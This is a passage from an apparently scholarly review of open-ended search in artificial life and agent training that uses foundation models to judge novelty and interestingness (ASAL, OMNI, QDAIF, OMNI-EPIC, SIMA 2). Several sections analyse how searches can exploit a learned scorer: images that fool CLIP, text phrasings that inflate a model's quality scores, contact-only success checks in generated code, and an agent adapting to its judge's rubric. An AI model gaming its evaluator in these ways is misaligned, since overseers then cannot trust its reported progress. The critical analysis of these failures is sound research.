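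Matching a prompt: choose θ to maximise the average over T of s(z(θ, T), p(T))

Novelty over time: choose θ to minimise the average over T of [the largest s(z(θ, T), z(θ, T′)) for any earlier T′]

Diversity across a set: choose θ₀, …, θₙ to minimise the average over θ and T of [the largest s(z(θ, T), z(θ′, T)) for any other θ′ in the set]

In the first formula, p(T) is CLIP's embedding of a phrase, such as "a caterpillar", that the researcher wants the picture to match at step T. The researcher can give one phrase for the end of the run or several for different moments.

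The second formula compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same run. It is the novelty formula with k = 1 and the simulation's own earlier pictures as the archive. Suppose the program samples four frames from each of two simulations. The first alternates between two pictures, so its third and fourth frames repeat its first and second. The second simulation keeps changing.

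| Frame | Similarity to the nearest earlier frame, looping | Similarity to the nearest earlier frame, changing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.65 |

The search favours the simulation with the lower average, which is the one that keeps changing. In preliminary experiments, this worked better than rewarding the variance of the embeddings. This may be because a simulation that alternates forever between two very different pictures has high variance but produces nothing new after the second frame.

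The third formula makes the same comparison between simulations. It gives a higher score to a set in which even the two most similar simulations look different. Kumar and colleagues use it to map what a substrate can produce.

### The search for an open-ended automaton

Each cell in a Life-like automaton has eight neighbours, so between zero and eight of them can be alive. For each of these nine counts, one setting determines whether an empty cell comes to life and another whether a live cell survives. These 18 yes-or-no settings give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible automata. The best known is John Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours and a live cell survives if it has two or three.

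There are few enough of these automata to test them all. Kumar and colleagues ran each one from 256 random starts on a 64 × 64 grid, about 67 million runs in total. Each run lasted 2,048 steps, and the novelty score used 32 frames from it. The highest-scoring automata produced shifting patterns that neither died down nor dissolved into noise, a regime researchers often call the edge of chaos. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%.

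That ranking is the main check on the score, because people had found the Game of Life interesting long before CLIP existed. The check is weak, since the top 5% contains about 13,000 automata and a score unrelated to interest would still have a one in 20 chance of placing any given automaton there. The Game of Life is also famous mostly for what people have built in it from carefully arranged starting patterns, but from a random start it typically settles eventually into still blocks and small oscillators.

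Kumar and colleagues also plot the paths of three automata through CLIP's representation. The automaton chosen by the CLIP score moves further than the Game of Life, while one chosen by pixel novelty stays in a small region. This comparison is partly circular, because the search selected the first automaton for how far it moved in that same representation. The researchers infer that a sequence that keeps changing in CLIP's representation will also keep looking new to a person, but they did not test this with human viewers.

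ASAL didn't search for open-ended simulations in the other substrates. Preliminary experiments suggested that Lenia and Boids have trouble producing anything new for long. The paper suggests that neural cellular automata may have the opposite problem, because they can draw so many things that the search might find change without meaningful structure. It still describes this as a promising direction. ASAL's evidence on open-endedness therefore comes from one substrate, where the program could score every candidate instead of searching an enormous space for high scores.

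### Caterpillars, cells and flocks

Kumar and colleagues used ASAL's other two scores to search larger spaces. To match a prompt in Lenia, Boids and Particle Life, they used an evolutionary optimiser that tested 16 simulations at a time for 10,000 rounds. Many of the final images resemble their prompts, and the authors attribute the failures mostly to limits on what images the substrate can produce. In neural cellular automata, they could follow the gradient of the score directly, and they used sequences of prompts as targets. One sequence was "one cell" followed by "two cells", which they say gives an update rule that inherently enables self-replication.

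The score does not fully support that reading, because CLIP embeds one still picture at a time. A second cell that appeared out of nowhere would score as high as one that split off from the first. Telling the two cases apart would require examining the frames in between or the rule itself.

In a more quantitative experiment on the Particle Life caterpillar, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of particles and measured how well the result matched "a caterpillar". Caterpillars appeared only with at least 1,000 particles, which they connect to the physicist Philip Anderson's argument that large collections of simple parts behave in ways a few parts do not. When they varied the forces one at a time, the force between green and yellow particles affected the match most. The measurements are useful, but they rely on CLIP to identify caterpillars, and a small swarm may have too few particles to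 form the shape.

Diversity search produced the most striking images. The program kept 8,192 simulations. In each of 100,000 rounds, it added 32 mutated copies, then removed 32 simulations one at a time, each time choosing the one with the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbours. In Boids, the search rediscovered ordinary flocking and found groups that circle or move like snakes. In Lenia, it found many forms that look like cells and bacteria. Kumar and colleagues describe many of these forms as previously unseen, but they report no systematic comparison with the forms that Lenia researchers had already catalogued, and they centred the Lenia search on a pattern that an earlier researcher had found.

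To test how much the pretrained model matters, the researchers repeated the diversity search in Lenia and Boids using raw pixels and then DINOv2, a model trained on images without any text. CLIP's results looked slightly better than DINOv2's, and both looked clearly better than those from pixels. The researchers made this comparison by eye, and judged the same way how well pictures matched prompts and whether the best automata were at the edge of chaos. No independent viewers rated the results, and the numbers the paper does give come from CLIP, which was also the scorer in the search.

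An informal comparison can be convincing when the difference is large, and other evidence also counts against pixels. The small gap between CLIP and DINOv2 is more surprising. Hughes and colleagues expected foundation models to help because people write about what interests them, yet DINOv2, which was trained without text, did almost as well as CLIP. Its training images still reflect what people choose to photograph, so it may have learned something about human taste from them. A simpler explanation is that a good measure of visual similarity is enough for this task.

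Another option is to learn a representation from the simulations themselves. LeniaBreeder, a 2024 system, can run MAP-Elites-style search on features that a network learns from Lenia patterns. Kumar and colleagues argue that pictures from a single substrate are too uniform to teach a network what people would find different. This is plausible, but their ablation did not include such a network.

### ASAL++: a second model writes the prompts

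With ASAL's prompt matching, a person has to decide in advance what the simulation should become. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) leaves most of that decision to a second model. Its method, ASAL++, starts with a phrase from a person and optimises a Lenia simulation to match it for 2,000 steps, using CLIP as before. It then gives a video of the result to Gemma-3, a small open model that accepts images and text, and prompts it for a next target that differs significantly from the past and leads to interesting lifelike behaviour. The search continues from the best simulation so far with the new target, and stops after eight rounds.

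Baid and colleagues tried two versions of the search from nine starting phrases. In one, the simulation has to match only the newest prompt. In the other, it has to pass through all the prompts so far, in order, within a single run. With only the newest prompt, the simulations jumped between unrelated forms, and a purple glider from the first round of one search had vanished by the second. With the full list, the stages were easier to follow, such as a microbe that grew into clusters and then began to move. But each new prompt then had less influence, and the search sometimes got stuck, as when Gemma-3, starting from "a flower", repeated the word "fragment" in the last four rounds.

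Baid and colleagues measure novelty within each run as 1 minus ASAL's similarity, so higher is better. Between the first round and the last, this score rose by an average of 0.009 (with an error of 0.004) when only the newest prompt counted, which is a small gain. When all prompts counted, it rose by 0.002 (with the same error), which is indistinguishable from zero.

The averages were 0.052 and 0.049, so a typical frame had a similarity of about 0.95 to its nearest predecessor. Neighbouring frames of any smooth film look alike, so the score depends heavily on how far apart the frames are, and it makes little sense to compare scores from different spacings.

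It is also unclear whether the new prompts caused the gain. The baseline was the first round, which is ordinary ASAL, and by the last round the search had done eight times as many optimisation steps. Baid and colleagues found that 4,000 steps gave a more convincing caterpillar than 2,000, so extra optimisation alone can change the result. A fairer baseline would have used the original prompt for all eight rounds. The main attraction of the first version is variety between rounds, but the score measures only variety within a run, so the claim of variety between rounds is based on looking at the pictures.

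Gemma-3 also tended to propose biological themes. Given a simulation optimised to look like a pepperoni pizza, it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data associates Lenia with biology. A model that proposes targets can thus narrow a search, as a poor scorer can, by repeatedly steering it towards the same few ideas. Gemma-3 was a lightweight model even in 2025, and a larger one might have been less repetitive.

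*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaces Picbreeder's users with vision-language models. In *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026), reinforcement learning agents set their own goals and learn to control self-organising patterns as well as discover them. A third group has recently tried to do without a neural scorer.

### Still frames and moving systems

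ASAL computes its novelty score from a series of still images, so it can miss differences in motion, which is much of what makes a simulation lifelike. In the automata experiment, 32 frames represented 2,048 steps, or roughly one frame for every 64 steps. Between two frames, a structure might creep across the grid, or it might dissolve while a similar one forms elsewhere. If both cases produce the same frames, they get the same score. Both Kumar and colleagues and Baid and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a model that embeds video.

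In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) instead compute a score from the motion itself. They object that neural scores are black boxes with no connection to physical theories of complexity. The first of their formula's two stages divides a run into short windows and measures how differently the parts of the system behave in each one. If a share p of the particles moves one way and the rest another, the result is 2p(1 − p) times the distance between the two kinds of motion. It is zero when all the particles behave alike and largest when they split evenly.

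This gives a series of values over time, h. The second stage smooths the series over longer and longer periods r and measures how much it changes from one period to the next:

MSPD = the average over r of ‖∂h_r / ∂ log r‖² / (‖h_r‖² + η²)

Here h_r is the series smoothed over the period r, and η is a small constant that keeps a nearly empty series from getting a high score. A system whose parts always differ by the same amount scores zero, because smoothing leaves a constant series unchanged. A system scores well only if the differences between its parts vary on several timescales.

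Akhtyrchenko and colleagues swept the same 262,144 automata as ASAL and also optimised a mass-conserving version of Lenia and a variant of Particle Life. In all three, the selected systems outscored random ones, which mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A more informative result is that states whose parts varied more in behaviour had less predictable futures. Runs restarted from these states diverged more than runs restarted from uniform states.

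To measure that divergence, however, they needed a distance between pictures, so they went back to a pretrained image encoder, following ASAL. They warn that renderings of automata and particles may be unlike anything in the encoder's training data, so its distances may be noisy or emphasise the wrong features, but they still consider it better than comparing pixels. They had also planned to compare the richness of their systems with that of systems optimised by neural scores, but found no workable way to measure it. An explicit formula is easier to interpret, but without that comparison it is unclear whether it finds simulations that people would rather watch.

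### Novelty without learnability

ASAL's novelty score also covers only half of Hughes and colleagues' definition. It penalises repetition but doesn't require earlier frames to help an observer predict later ones. A slideshow of unrelated photographs would therefore score extremely well, even though its earlier frames don't help predict the later ones. Kumar and colleagues recognise this danger, noting that the most expressive substrate would simply set every pixel of a video and would be useless for studying how complex behaviour emerges from simple rules.

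In ASAL, learnability has to come from the substrate. An automaton with 18 settings follows the same simple rule at every step, so each pattern it produces is at least connected to the earlier ones. The more freedom the substrate has, the less one can infer from a good novelty score. This fits the decision to leave neural cellular automata out of the open-endedness experiments.

The runs are also finite, so a simulation with a good score may stop changing right after the last step. The average can also hide a decline in novelty during the run. In the four-frame example, the winning simulation's similarities rose from 0.6 to 0.7, so each new frame was less novel than the one before. Plotting the similarities over time would show such a decline, and repeating the search with longer runs would show whether the same simulations still score best.

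### Whether a search could fool CLIP

The fooling images are a reason to worry about CLIP, but the same problem may not apply to ASAL. Nguyen and colleagues tested classifiers from the early 2010s with a fixed list of labels, and CLIP learnt from a much wider range of pictures and descriptions. ASAL's experiments also differ in how strongly they optimise against the model. Choosing the best of 262,144 automata is mild selection, with little room to construct a picture that exploits CLIP. Kumar and colleagues also used gradient descent to match neural cellular automata to prompts over a million iterations, which is much closer to the conditions in which the classifiers failed.

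Failures in prompt matching are easy to see, since anyone can check whether a picture looks like a caterpillar. Novelty has no such target. If a slight change in texture shifts CLIP's embedding, the score improves, and a viewer who sees nothing new has no label to check the picture against. Kumar and colleagues also allow for the search to change the renderer, which draws the simulation, in substrates such as neural cellular automata, whose raw states mean nothing to a person. The search could then raise a simulation's novelty score by changing its colours without changing its underlying behaviour, much as backgrounds raised the confidence scores of the 3D objects.

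One response is to restrict how the search builds its artefacts. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) reports that generating solutions through a hierarchy made them less likely to fool neural networks. Another is to search with one model and check the results with a second. Older experiments by Nguyen and colleagues suggest how much this check might catch. About 64% of the images they evolved for one classifier got the same label from a second classifier that differed only in its random starting weights, and about 20% did when the second classifier had a different architecture. A second model exposes more of the errors specific to the scorer when it differs more from the scorer, but errors that both models share will still pass. CLIP and DINOv2 were trained differently, which makes them a reasonable pair for this test, although Kumar and colleagues used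 them only as alternative scorers.

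## Interestingness judged by a language model

Embedding distance measures how different two artefacts are, but not whether the difference matters. A robot that can kick a ball into a goal could practise the same kick from thousands of slightly different spots, and a person would lose interest after the first few. Researchers have mostly used language models to judge interestingness in systems that choose the next task for an agent to learn.

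### Novel, difficult, learnable, interesting

A task is novel if it is far from earlier tasks in some representation. It is difficult if the agent usually fails at it, and learnable if practice would raise the agent's success rate. (Hughes and colleagues defined learnability in terms of an observer's predictions, but here it concerns the agent's skill.) A task is interesting if an observer thinks it is worth keeping or pursuing.

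Suppose a small wheeled robot can already cross a bridge with moving segments and can usually kick a ball into a goal. Each of these tasks has one of the four properties and lacks the others:

| Task | Novel | Difficult | Learnable | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive forward over a floor pattern it has never seen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Score 10,000 goals in a row without a miss | No | Yes | No | No |
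| Kick the ball from 20 cm further to the left | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the same moving bridge again | No | No | No | Yes |

The last task is worth keeping in an archive because harder tasks can build on it, but the robot would learn nothing from more practice. A system that chooses what to train on next therefore needs a narrower definition of "interesting", and *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) uses the word to mean worthwhile and novel. By that definition, the moving bridge stopped being interesting once the robot had mastered it.

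### OMNI

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) combines a measurement of what an agent can currently learn with a language model's judgment of what would be interesting to learn. Its first version came out in June 2023.

The measurement, called learning progress, comes from earlier work on training curricula. The program records how often the agent succeeds at each task, then corrects for luck. If an agent acting at random succeeds at rate p₀ and the trained agent succeeds at rate p, the corrected rate is (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀). For example, if random actions solve a task 20% of the time and the trained agent solves it 60% of the time, the corrected rate is 0.5.

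The program keeps two running averages of this rate. The fast one follows recent results, and the slow one lags behind it. A gap between them means that the agent's performance is changing:

learning progress = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = (1 − c)p / (p + c(1 − 2p)) and c = 0.1

The function f maps 0 to 0, 0.1 to 0.5 and 1 to 1, which stretches the low end of the scale. Without it, the first rare successes at a hard task would have little effect. Because of the absolute value, a falling success rate also counts, so the program returns to tasks that the agent is forgetting.

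Learning progress rules out tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it cannot yet do, but many dull tasks remain. For example, an agent that has just learnt to collect one piece of wood can make progress on collecting two, then three, then four. OMNI therefore tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. An interesting task gets a weight of 1 and a boring one a weight of 0.001. OMNI multiplies this weight by the one from learning progress to determine how often it picks the task.

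The following example has four tasks with invented success rates. For simplicity, the chance of picking a task is proportional to its learning progress.

| Task | Fast average | Slow average | Learning progress | Interest weight | Chance by progress alone | Chance with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Collect two pieces of wood | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 50% | 0.1% |
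| Build a table | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Mine a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Uniform sampling would give each task 25%, so half the training would go to two tasks, one the agent has mastered and one it cannot start. Learning progress alone splits the training between the table and the second piece of wood. The function f gives the table's rise of 5 percentage points the same weight as the wood's rise of 15. Adding the language model's judgement moves nearly all the training to the table.

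The diamond stays at zero, although the model labels it interesting, until the agent happens to succeed at it, perhaps using skills from other tasks. The model's labels also strongly affect what the agent practises. If the model had swapped its labels for the wood and the table, the agent would have practised building a table about once in a thousand attempts and would have taken longer to learn anything that requires a table.

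Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft; BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow short written instructions; and AI2-THOR, which simulates rooms in a house. OMNI outperformed both uniform sampling and learning progress alone. In Crafter, however, the researchers had padded the list of tasks with numerical repeats, such as collecting several of the same item, which a language model can spot from the wording alone. The experiment is good evidence that filtering out obvious repeats helps an agent learn, but weaker evidence that a language model can make finer judgements about what is interesting.

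This limits how well the result can support claims made elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues cite OMNI when they write that foundation models "capture human notions of interestingness", so their statement isn't independent support for OMNI's result.

### Scoring the quality and kind of a text

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023), published a few months after OMNI, applies MAP-Elites to creative writing and gives a language model more to judge than OMNI does. A language model writes new texts by imitating examples from the archive. A model also rates each text's quality and assigns it to a cell, which are the two measurements MAP-Elites needs.

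The program measures quality by prompting the model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good short story about a spy and a politician, and using the probabilities the model gives to the two answers. It chooses the cell with a similar prompt, such as whether the story is a romance or a horror story. If the model gives horror a probability near 1, the story goes at one end of a row of 20 cells, and an ambiguous story goes near the middle. Bradley and colleagues made the cells narrower towards the ends because equal changes in the model's probabilities did not match equal changes in how the texts read.

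They used this method for opinions about plant-based food and for stories about the spy and the politician. For each, they ran five searches of 2,000 iterations and added up the best quality score in every cell. The method's total was significantly higher than those of all four baselines, which included a search for quality alone and repeated sampling from a fixed prompt.

Six human annotators, who were co-authors and colleagues of the researchers, saw a smaller difference when they read texts without knowing which method had produced them. The two methods nearly tied when the researchers recalculated the totals from the annotators' ratings and categories, with 0.772 for the new method and 0.767 for the fixed prompt. The annotators rated individual texts from the fixed prompt slightly higher, at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.9. Each set they read had only five texts, so these small differences mean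 little. Still, the new method won clearly only when the model that had guided the search also scored the texts.

Agreement is higher on a text's category than on its quality. Annotators assigned each text to one of two categories, such as romance or horror, or to neither.

| Comparison | Agreement on the category |
|---|---|
| Two annotators with each other | 73% |
| The model with an annotator | 73% |
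| The model with the annotators, where the two agreed | 82% |
| The same, leaving out texts they called neutral | 95% |

The model thus agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. Judging whether a story is good is harder than recognising it as horror. The model's quality scores rose with the annotators' ratings over most of the range, but the relationship disappeared for scores between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the model's scores without improving the text. A search that keeps the highest-scoring text in each cell tends to end up in this range.

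The study also compared asking a language model with measuring distances between embeddings. In all four matched pairs of runs on the opinions task, the annotators' total was higher for the version that asked a model, for example 0.617 against 0.308. Each run again had only five texts, but the result suggests that embeddings may not work as well for writing as they did for pictures of simulations, where visual difference was most of what mattered.

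In a further experiment, GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them by five genres and five tones. Evolving the poems for 200 iterations gave a score of 130, compared with 76 for simply requesting 200 poems. The evolutionary version improved when Bradley and colleagues told GPT-4 which genre and tone to aim for, but it scored about the same as a baseline that requested a new poem of a random genre and tone each time. Most of the gain apparently came from spreading the requests across genres and tones, which doesn't require evolution. Evolution did allow a poem to keep imagery from its parent, which a writer might value.

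People still had to choose the axes. Bradley and colleagues found that when the axis was whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. The model could place a story on an axis, but the search did not prompt it to assess whether the axis was a good one.

### OMNI-EPIC writes its own environments

OMNI chose among tasks in worlds that people had built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the worlds as well ("EPIC" stands for "Environments Programmed in Code"). The archive holds tasks, each stored as a description in English and a Python program that simulates it. It starts with three descriptions and grows as follows:

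1. The program picks a random task from the archive and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, using text embeddings. These include both solved and failed tasks.
2. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. A language model writes the environment code, which places the objects, moves them, calculates the reward and decides when an attempt ends. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and up to five attempts to fix it.
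4. A model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly new. If not, the program discards it.
5. A robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that lead to more reward. It starts from the control policy for the most similar solved task.
6. A separate function, also written by a language model, checks whether the robot has succeeded. A solved task enters the archive. A failed one goes back to step 3 for changes, and after several failures the archive stores it as failed.

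Step 4 is needed because step 2 is given only a few tasks at a time and could duplicate one stored elsewhere. Faldor and colleagues compare this process to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then checks the literature.

In one run, a simulated R2D2 robot that could drive, turn and jump had learnt to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learnt to cross it, starting from its policy for the bridge with moving segments. When the robot failed on an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

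OMNI measured learnability as learning progress, calculated from the agent's results. OMNI-EPIC can't do this for a new task, which has no results yet, so it relies on the language model to predict from the examples of success and failure what the robot could learn next.

### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments measured

The longest run covered 200 iterations without any training. Training would have taken too much compute, so Faldor and colleagues assumed that the robot would solve every task. The tasks included kicking balls, delivering objects, crossing platforms and searching a two-storey building. None of the starting tasks had moving objects, but many later ones did. The run shows how varied the model's proposals can be, but not that a robot could learn them. One task was to pick up bricks and planks on a building site and sort them into bins, but this robot cannot pick anything up.

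To measure variety, the researchers embedded all the tasks, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and counted how many grid squares they occupied. The full system filled more squares than either a version without the archive or a version that wasn't asked for interesting tasks. They report the difference as statistically significant, but with three runs per method, an exact version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.05 for a comparison between two methods. The direction of the result is plausible, and the size of the difference is more informative than the p-value.

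Faldor and colleagues also did five shorter runs with real training. For these they extended ANNECS, the count of new environments that a system creates and eventually solves, by requiring that a foundation model also find the task interesting given those already solved. The new count rose throughout the runs and was higher for the full system than for either control. They call this a "new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms. The measure is partly circular, because the full system uses a model to propose interesting tasks and the count uses a model to judge whether they are interesting. The runs were also short, with around 25 tasks each.

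In the run they describe in most detail, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed at six, and the interest check in step 4 rejected only one. Most of the effect of interestingness probably came from the instructions in step 2, but the control removed both the instructions and the check, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Other ablations removed one component at a time:

| Change | Tasks solved |
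|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Show the model random archive tasks, not similar ones | 5 |
| Show it no failed tasks | 7 |
| Don't tell it to consider what the robot can learn | 0 |

Each row describes a single run, so the exact numbers could easily have been different. The last row is still striking because its prompt asked for tasks that were novel, useful and fun to watch, in rich environments with many objects, and the robot learnt none of them. Asking for interesting tasks was useless in this system without some indication of what the robot could manage.

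Faldor and colleagues tested the value of old skills more thoroughly, with five repetitions on 25 tasks. Robots that started from an earlier policy solved a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for robots that started from scratch and had the same amount of training. The confidence intervals overlap, but the difference is large and fits what POET had shown about transfer. However, each policy specialized in one task, and the researchers did not test whether training on many tasks produced a more capable robot overall.

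The comparison with human judgement tested task success, not interestingness. Fifty participants watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time.

One reason may be that some success checks in the published code test only for contact. In one task, the robot must push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the wall. The check tests only whether the robot is touching the wall, so driving round the box and into the wall would pass. In the building-site task, a brick counts as in its bin once it touches the bin. The code builds the bin as a solid block, so no brick could go inside it.

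Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is harder to exploit than the reward because the robot doesn't train on it. That helps when only the reward is faulty. In the wall task, though, the reward function contains the same mistake and gives its bonus for jumping onto the wall whenever the robot newly touches it. A model that misdescribes success in one function may well misdescribe it in the other. The robot would then learn the wrong behaviour, which would pass the check and be available in the archive as a stepping stone for later tasks.

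### SIMA 2: judging from video

In 2024, OMNI-EPIC found vision-language models too inaccurate to judge success, so it used code instead. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) at Google DeepMind later built a training loop in which a model judged success from video alone.

SIMA 2 is an agent built on Gemini, Google's foundation model, that plays three-dimensional games using the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. In its self-improvement loop, one Gemini model sets a task that should be achievable from the current situation. The agent attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The SIMA Team adjusted the rubric until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of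 videos.

A judge that uses only video can work in any environment that a camera or a screen can show. OMNI-EPIC's checks are much more restricted because they read the positions of objects directly from the simulator, which is impossible in most commercial games and in the physical world.

The team tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not previously trained on. The original agent reached the success threshold on less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it reached the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But the same model scored the agent during training and in this comparison, so the agent's higher score may reflect better play or adaptation to the rubric, which the players had no chance to adapt to.

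A second experiment gives better evidence of real improvement. Gemini now chose the tasks, with instructions to focus on skills that help a player advance and skills the agent was weak at, such as using the crafting menu. A person then guided the trained agent through the game's sequence of technologies. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than the original SIMA 2. The game determines whether a shelter exists, so this result doesn't depend on Gemini's scores.

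The SIMA Team also ran the loop in worlds produced by Genie 3, a neural network that generates an interactive scene from a text description and updates it as the agent moves. The agent practised in city scenes, where its scores rose on nearly all tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, in natural landscapes where it had not practised. OMNI-EPIC had not tested this kind of transfer. An agent that had only learnt quirks of particular city scenes would be unlikely to improve in a forest. But the scores again came from Gemini, so the agent could still have learnt habits that Gemini scores highly in any scene.

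SIMA 2 provides less evidence about interestingness. Its task setter was instructed to consider what was achievable and what would advance the game, which is closer to pursuing a goal than to judging what is interestingly new. The SIMA Team notes that the task setter could also favour tasks that are interesting to learn, but reports no comparison with and without such a preference. The Genie 3 experiment used a set of tasks divided in advance into training and test tasks. The team suggests that the agent could go on inventing and learning tasks endlessly, which is a reasonable hope about the design, but the experiments cover only the first steps of that process.

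*FOUNDER* (2025) uses some of the same components for a different purpose. It trains agents in a learned world model with rewards derived from foundation models, and it uses "open-ended" to mean that an agent can follow free-form requests. Because users supply the tasks, the system does not need a model of interestingness.

Like Hughes and colleagues, *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) argues for agents that gather their own evidence by trial and error. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, separates methods that learn from a model's own judgements from methods that learn from experience in an environment. SIMA 2's loop does both, because its experience comes from a game but a model judges which experience was good. In Genie 3, a model also generates the environment. If the agent walks through a wall that Genie 3 drew badly, no game engine registers the error, and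 the judge sees only an agent that reached its target.

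## Whether a model's judgement matches what people find interesting

A search that uses a model of interestingness assumes that the model's judgement can stand in for a person's, and that a person's judgement is worth following. *OMNI* gives the original argument for this, which has four premises:

1. Foundation models absorb human notions of interest from their training data, because people write about what interests and bores them.
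2. Prompts, or distances between embeddings, draw these notions out.
3. The judgement stays sound when a search pushes against it by producing thousands of artefacts and keeping whatever the model likes.
4. What people find interesting tends to lead to further discoveries.

To support the last premise, *OMNI* cites children who pick up skills while playing and scientists who explore a new area before anyone knows its use. It also presents models as a way to avoid Goodhart's law, but the law applies to a model's judgements too. The argument needs all four premises, since a model might have learned what people like and still score poorly the strange things a search produces.

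### Agreement with people's ratings

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people recruited online and 12 language models to rate competition maths problems for interest on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the model, its average ratings for each problem explained between 48% and 78% of the variance in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages explained 72% of the variance in the other's, so the best models predicted the average rating about as well as another group of people would have. However, there were only 18 problems, and one was "What is 28 + 13?", which the researchers included as a deliberately dull control. A few easy cases like that can raise a correlation considerably.

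The models did worse at reproducing people's disagreements. People's ratings of a problem varied widely, while most models gave nearly the same rating every time. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move to match another set. The distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human sample. Between people and the models, it was 12.4 for the closest model, the small Mistral 7B, and over 21 for GPT-5 and o3, which were much stronger at mathematics. The models also differed from people in their reasons. When asked how much a simple and elegant statement matters, contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad gave answers across the whole range, while most models chose the same one or two options in 50 attempts.

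Another result suggests that some models were partly rating difficulty when asked to rate interest. A typical person's difficulty ratings explained 47% of the variance in their interest ratings. For the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the figure was 90% or more. Noise in individual people's ratings may account for part of the gap. Even so, a search that used one of these models as its judge could easily drift towards problems that are hard without being interesting.

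The wording of the question also matters. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) asked online workers and GPT-4o whether each of 1,000 photographs was interesting. Both said yes to nearly all of them, so the answers were useless for deciding what to keep. Asking which of two photographs was more interesting worked better, but in 36% of the 2,500 pairs GPT-4o chose the second photograph in both orders. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the majority of five people 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 74% on pairs where at least four of the five people chose the same photograph.

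Abdullahu and Grabner also tried to elicit the tastes of different groups by telling GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from Africa or North America, and younger or older. All eight versions made identical choices on the 116 pairs where the answers didn't depend on the order of presentation, so the prompt had apparently elicited a single general taste instead.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and judges have improved since then. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period and asked which had more citations. They tested each pair in both orders to guard against order bias. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, was right on 63.5% of pairs and GPT-5.4 on 81.6%. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on citation data raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model did equally well on papers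 from 2025, which were newer than any in its training pairs. When prompting a model produces only weak judgements, a better model or direct training can therefore produce much more accurate ones, at least where there is a record of people's choices to train on.

The most worrying result for open-ended search comes from a smaller experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand and asked 30 new participants to rate the rest. People found many of the problems interesting, and each model's problems averaged around 60 out of 100. But models that had been good judges of human-written problems could not reliably tell which of these people would prefer. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with people's, which explains about 11% of the variance and could be due to chance.

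Agreement may have dropped partly because the model-written problems were closer to one another in quality and so harder to rank. The drop still matters for open-ended search, where people make almost none of the artefacts. It also appeared before any search had begun to select for the judge's approval.

### What mathematicians single out

The ratings people give on request may not match the choices they make when the outcome matters to them. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, therefore inferred interest from choices that mathematicians had already made for their own purposes. Most of the data come from Mathlib, a library of more than 200,000 theorems with computer-checked proofs. Gangloff recorded whether contributors had marked a theorem as a main result of its file, whether a curator had put it on a list (such as a list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate syllabus),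 and whether its description gave it a name, as with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Few theorems met more than one of these criteria.

Gangloff then measured how well various scores could pick out these theorems, using AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a singled-out theorem above an ordinary one. For example, if mathematicians singled out two theorems out of five, there would be six pairs of a singled-out theorem and an ordinary one. A score that put five of those pairs in the right order would have an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same branch of mathematics, so a score could not do better simply by favouring branches with more famous results.

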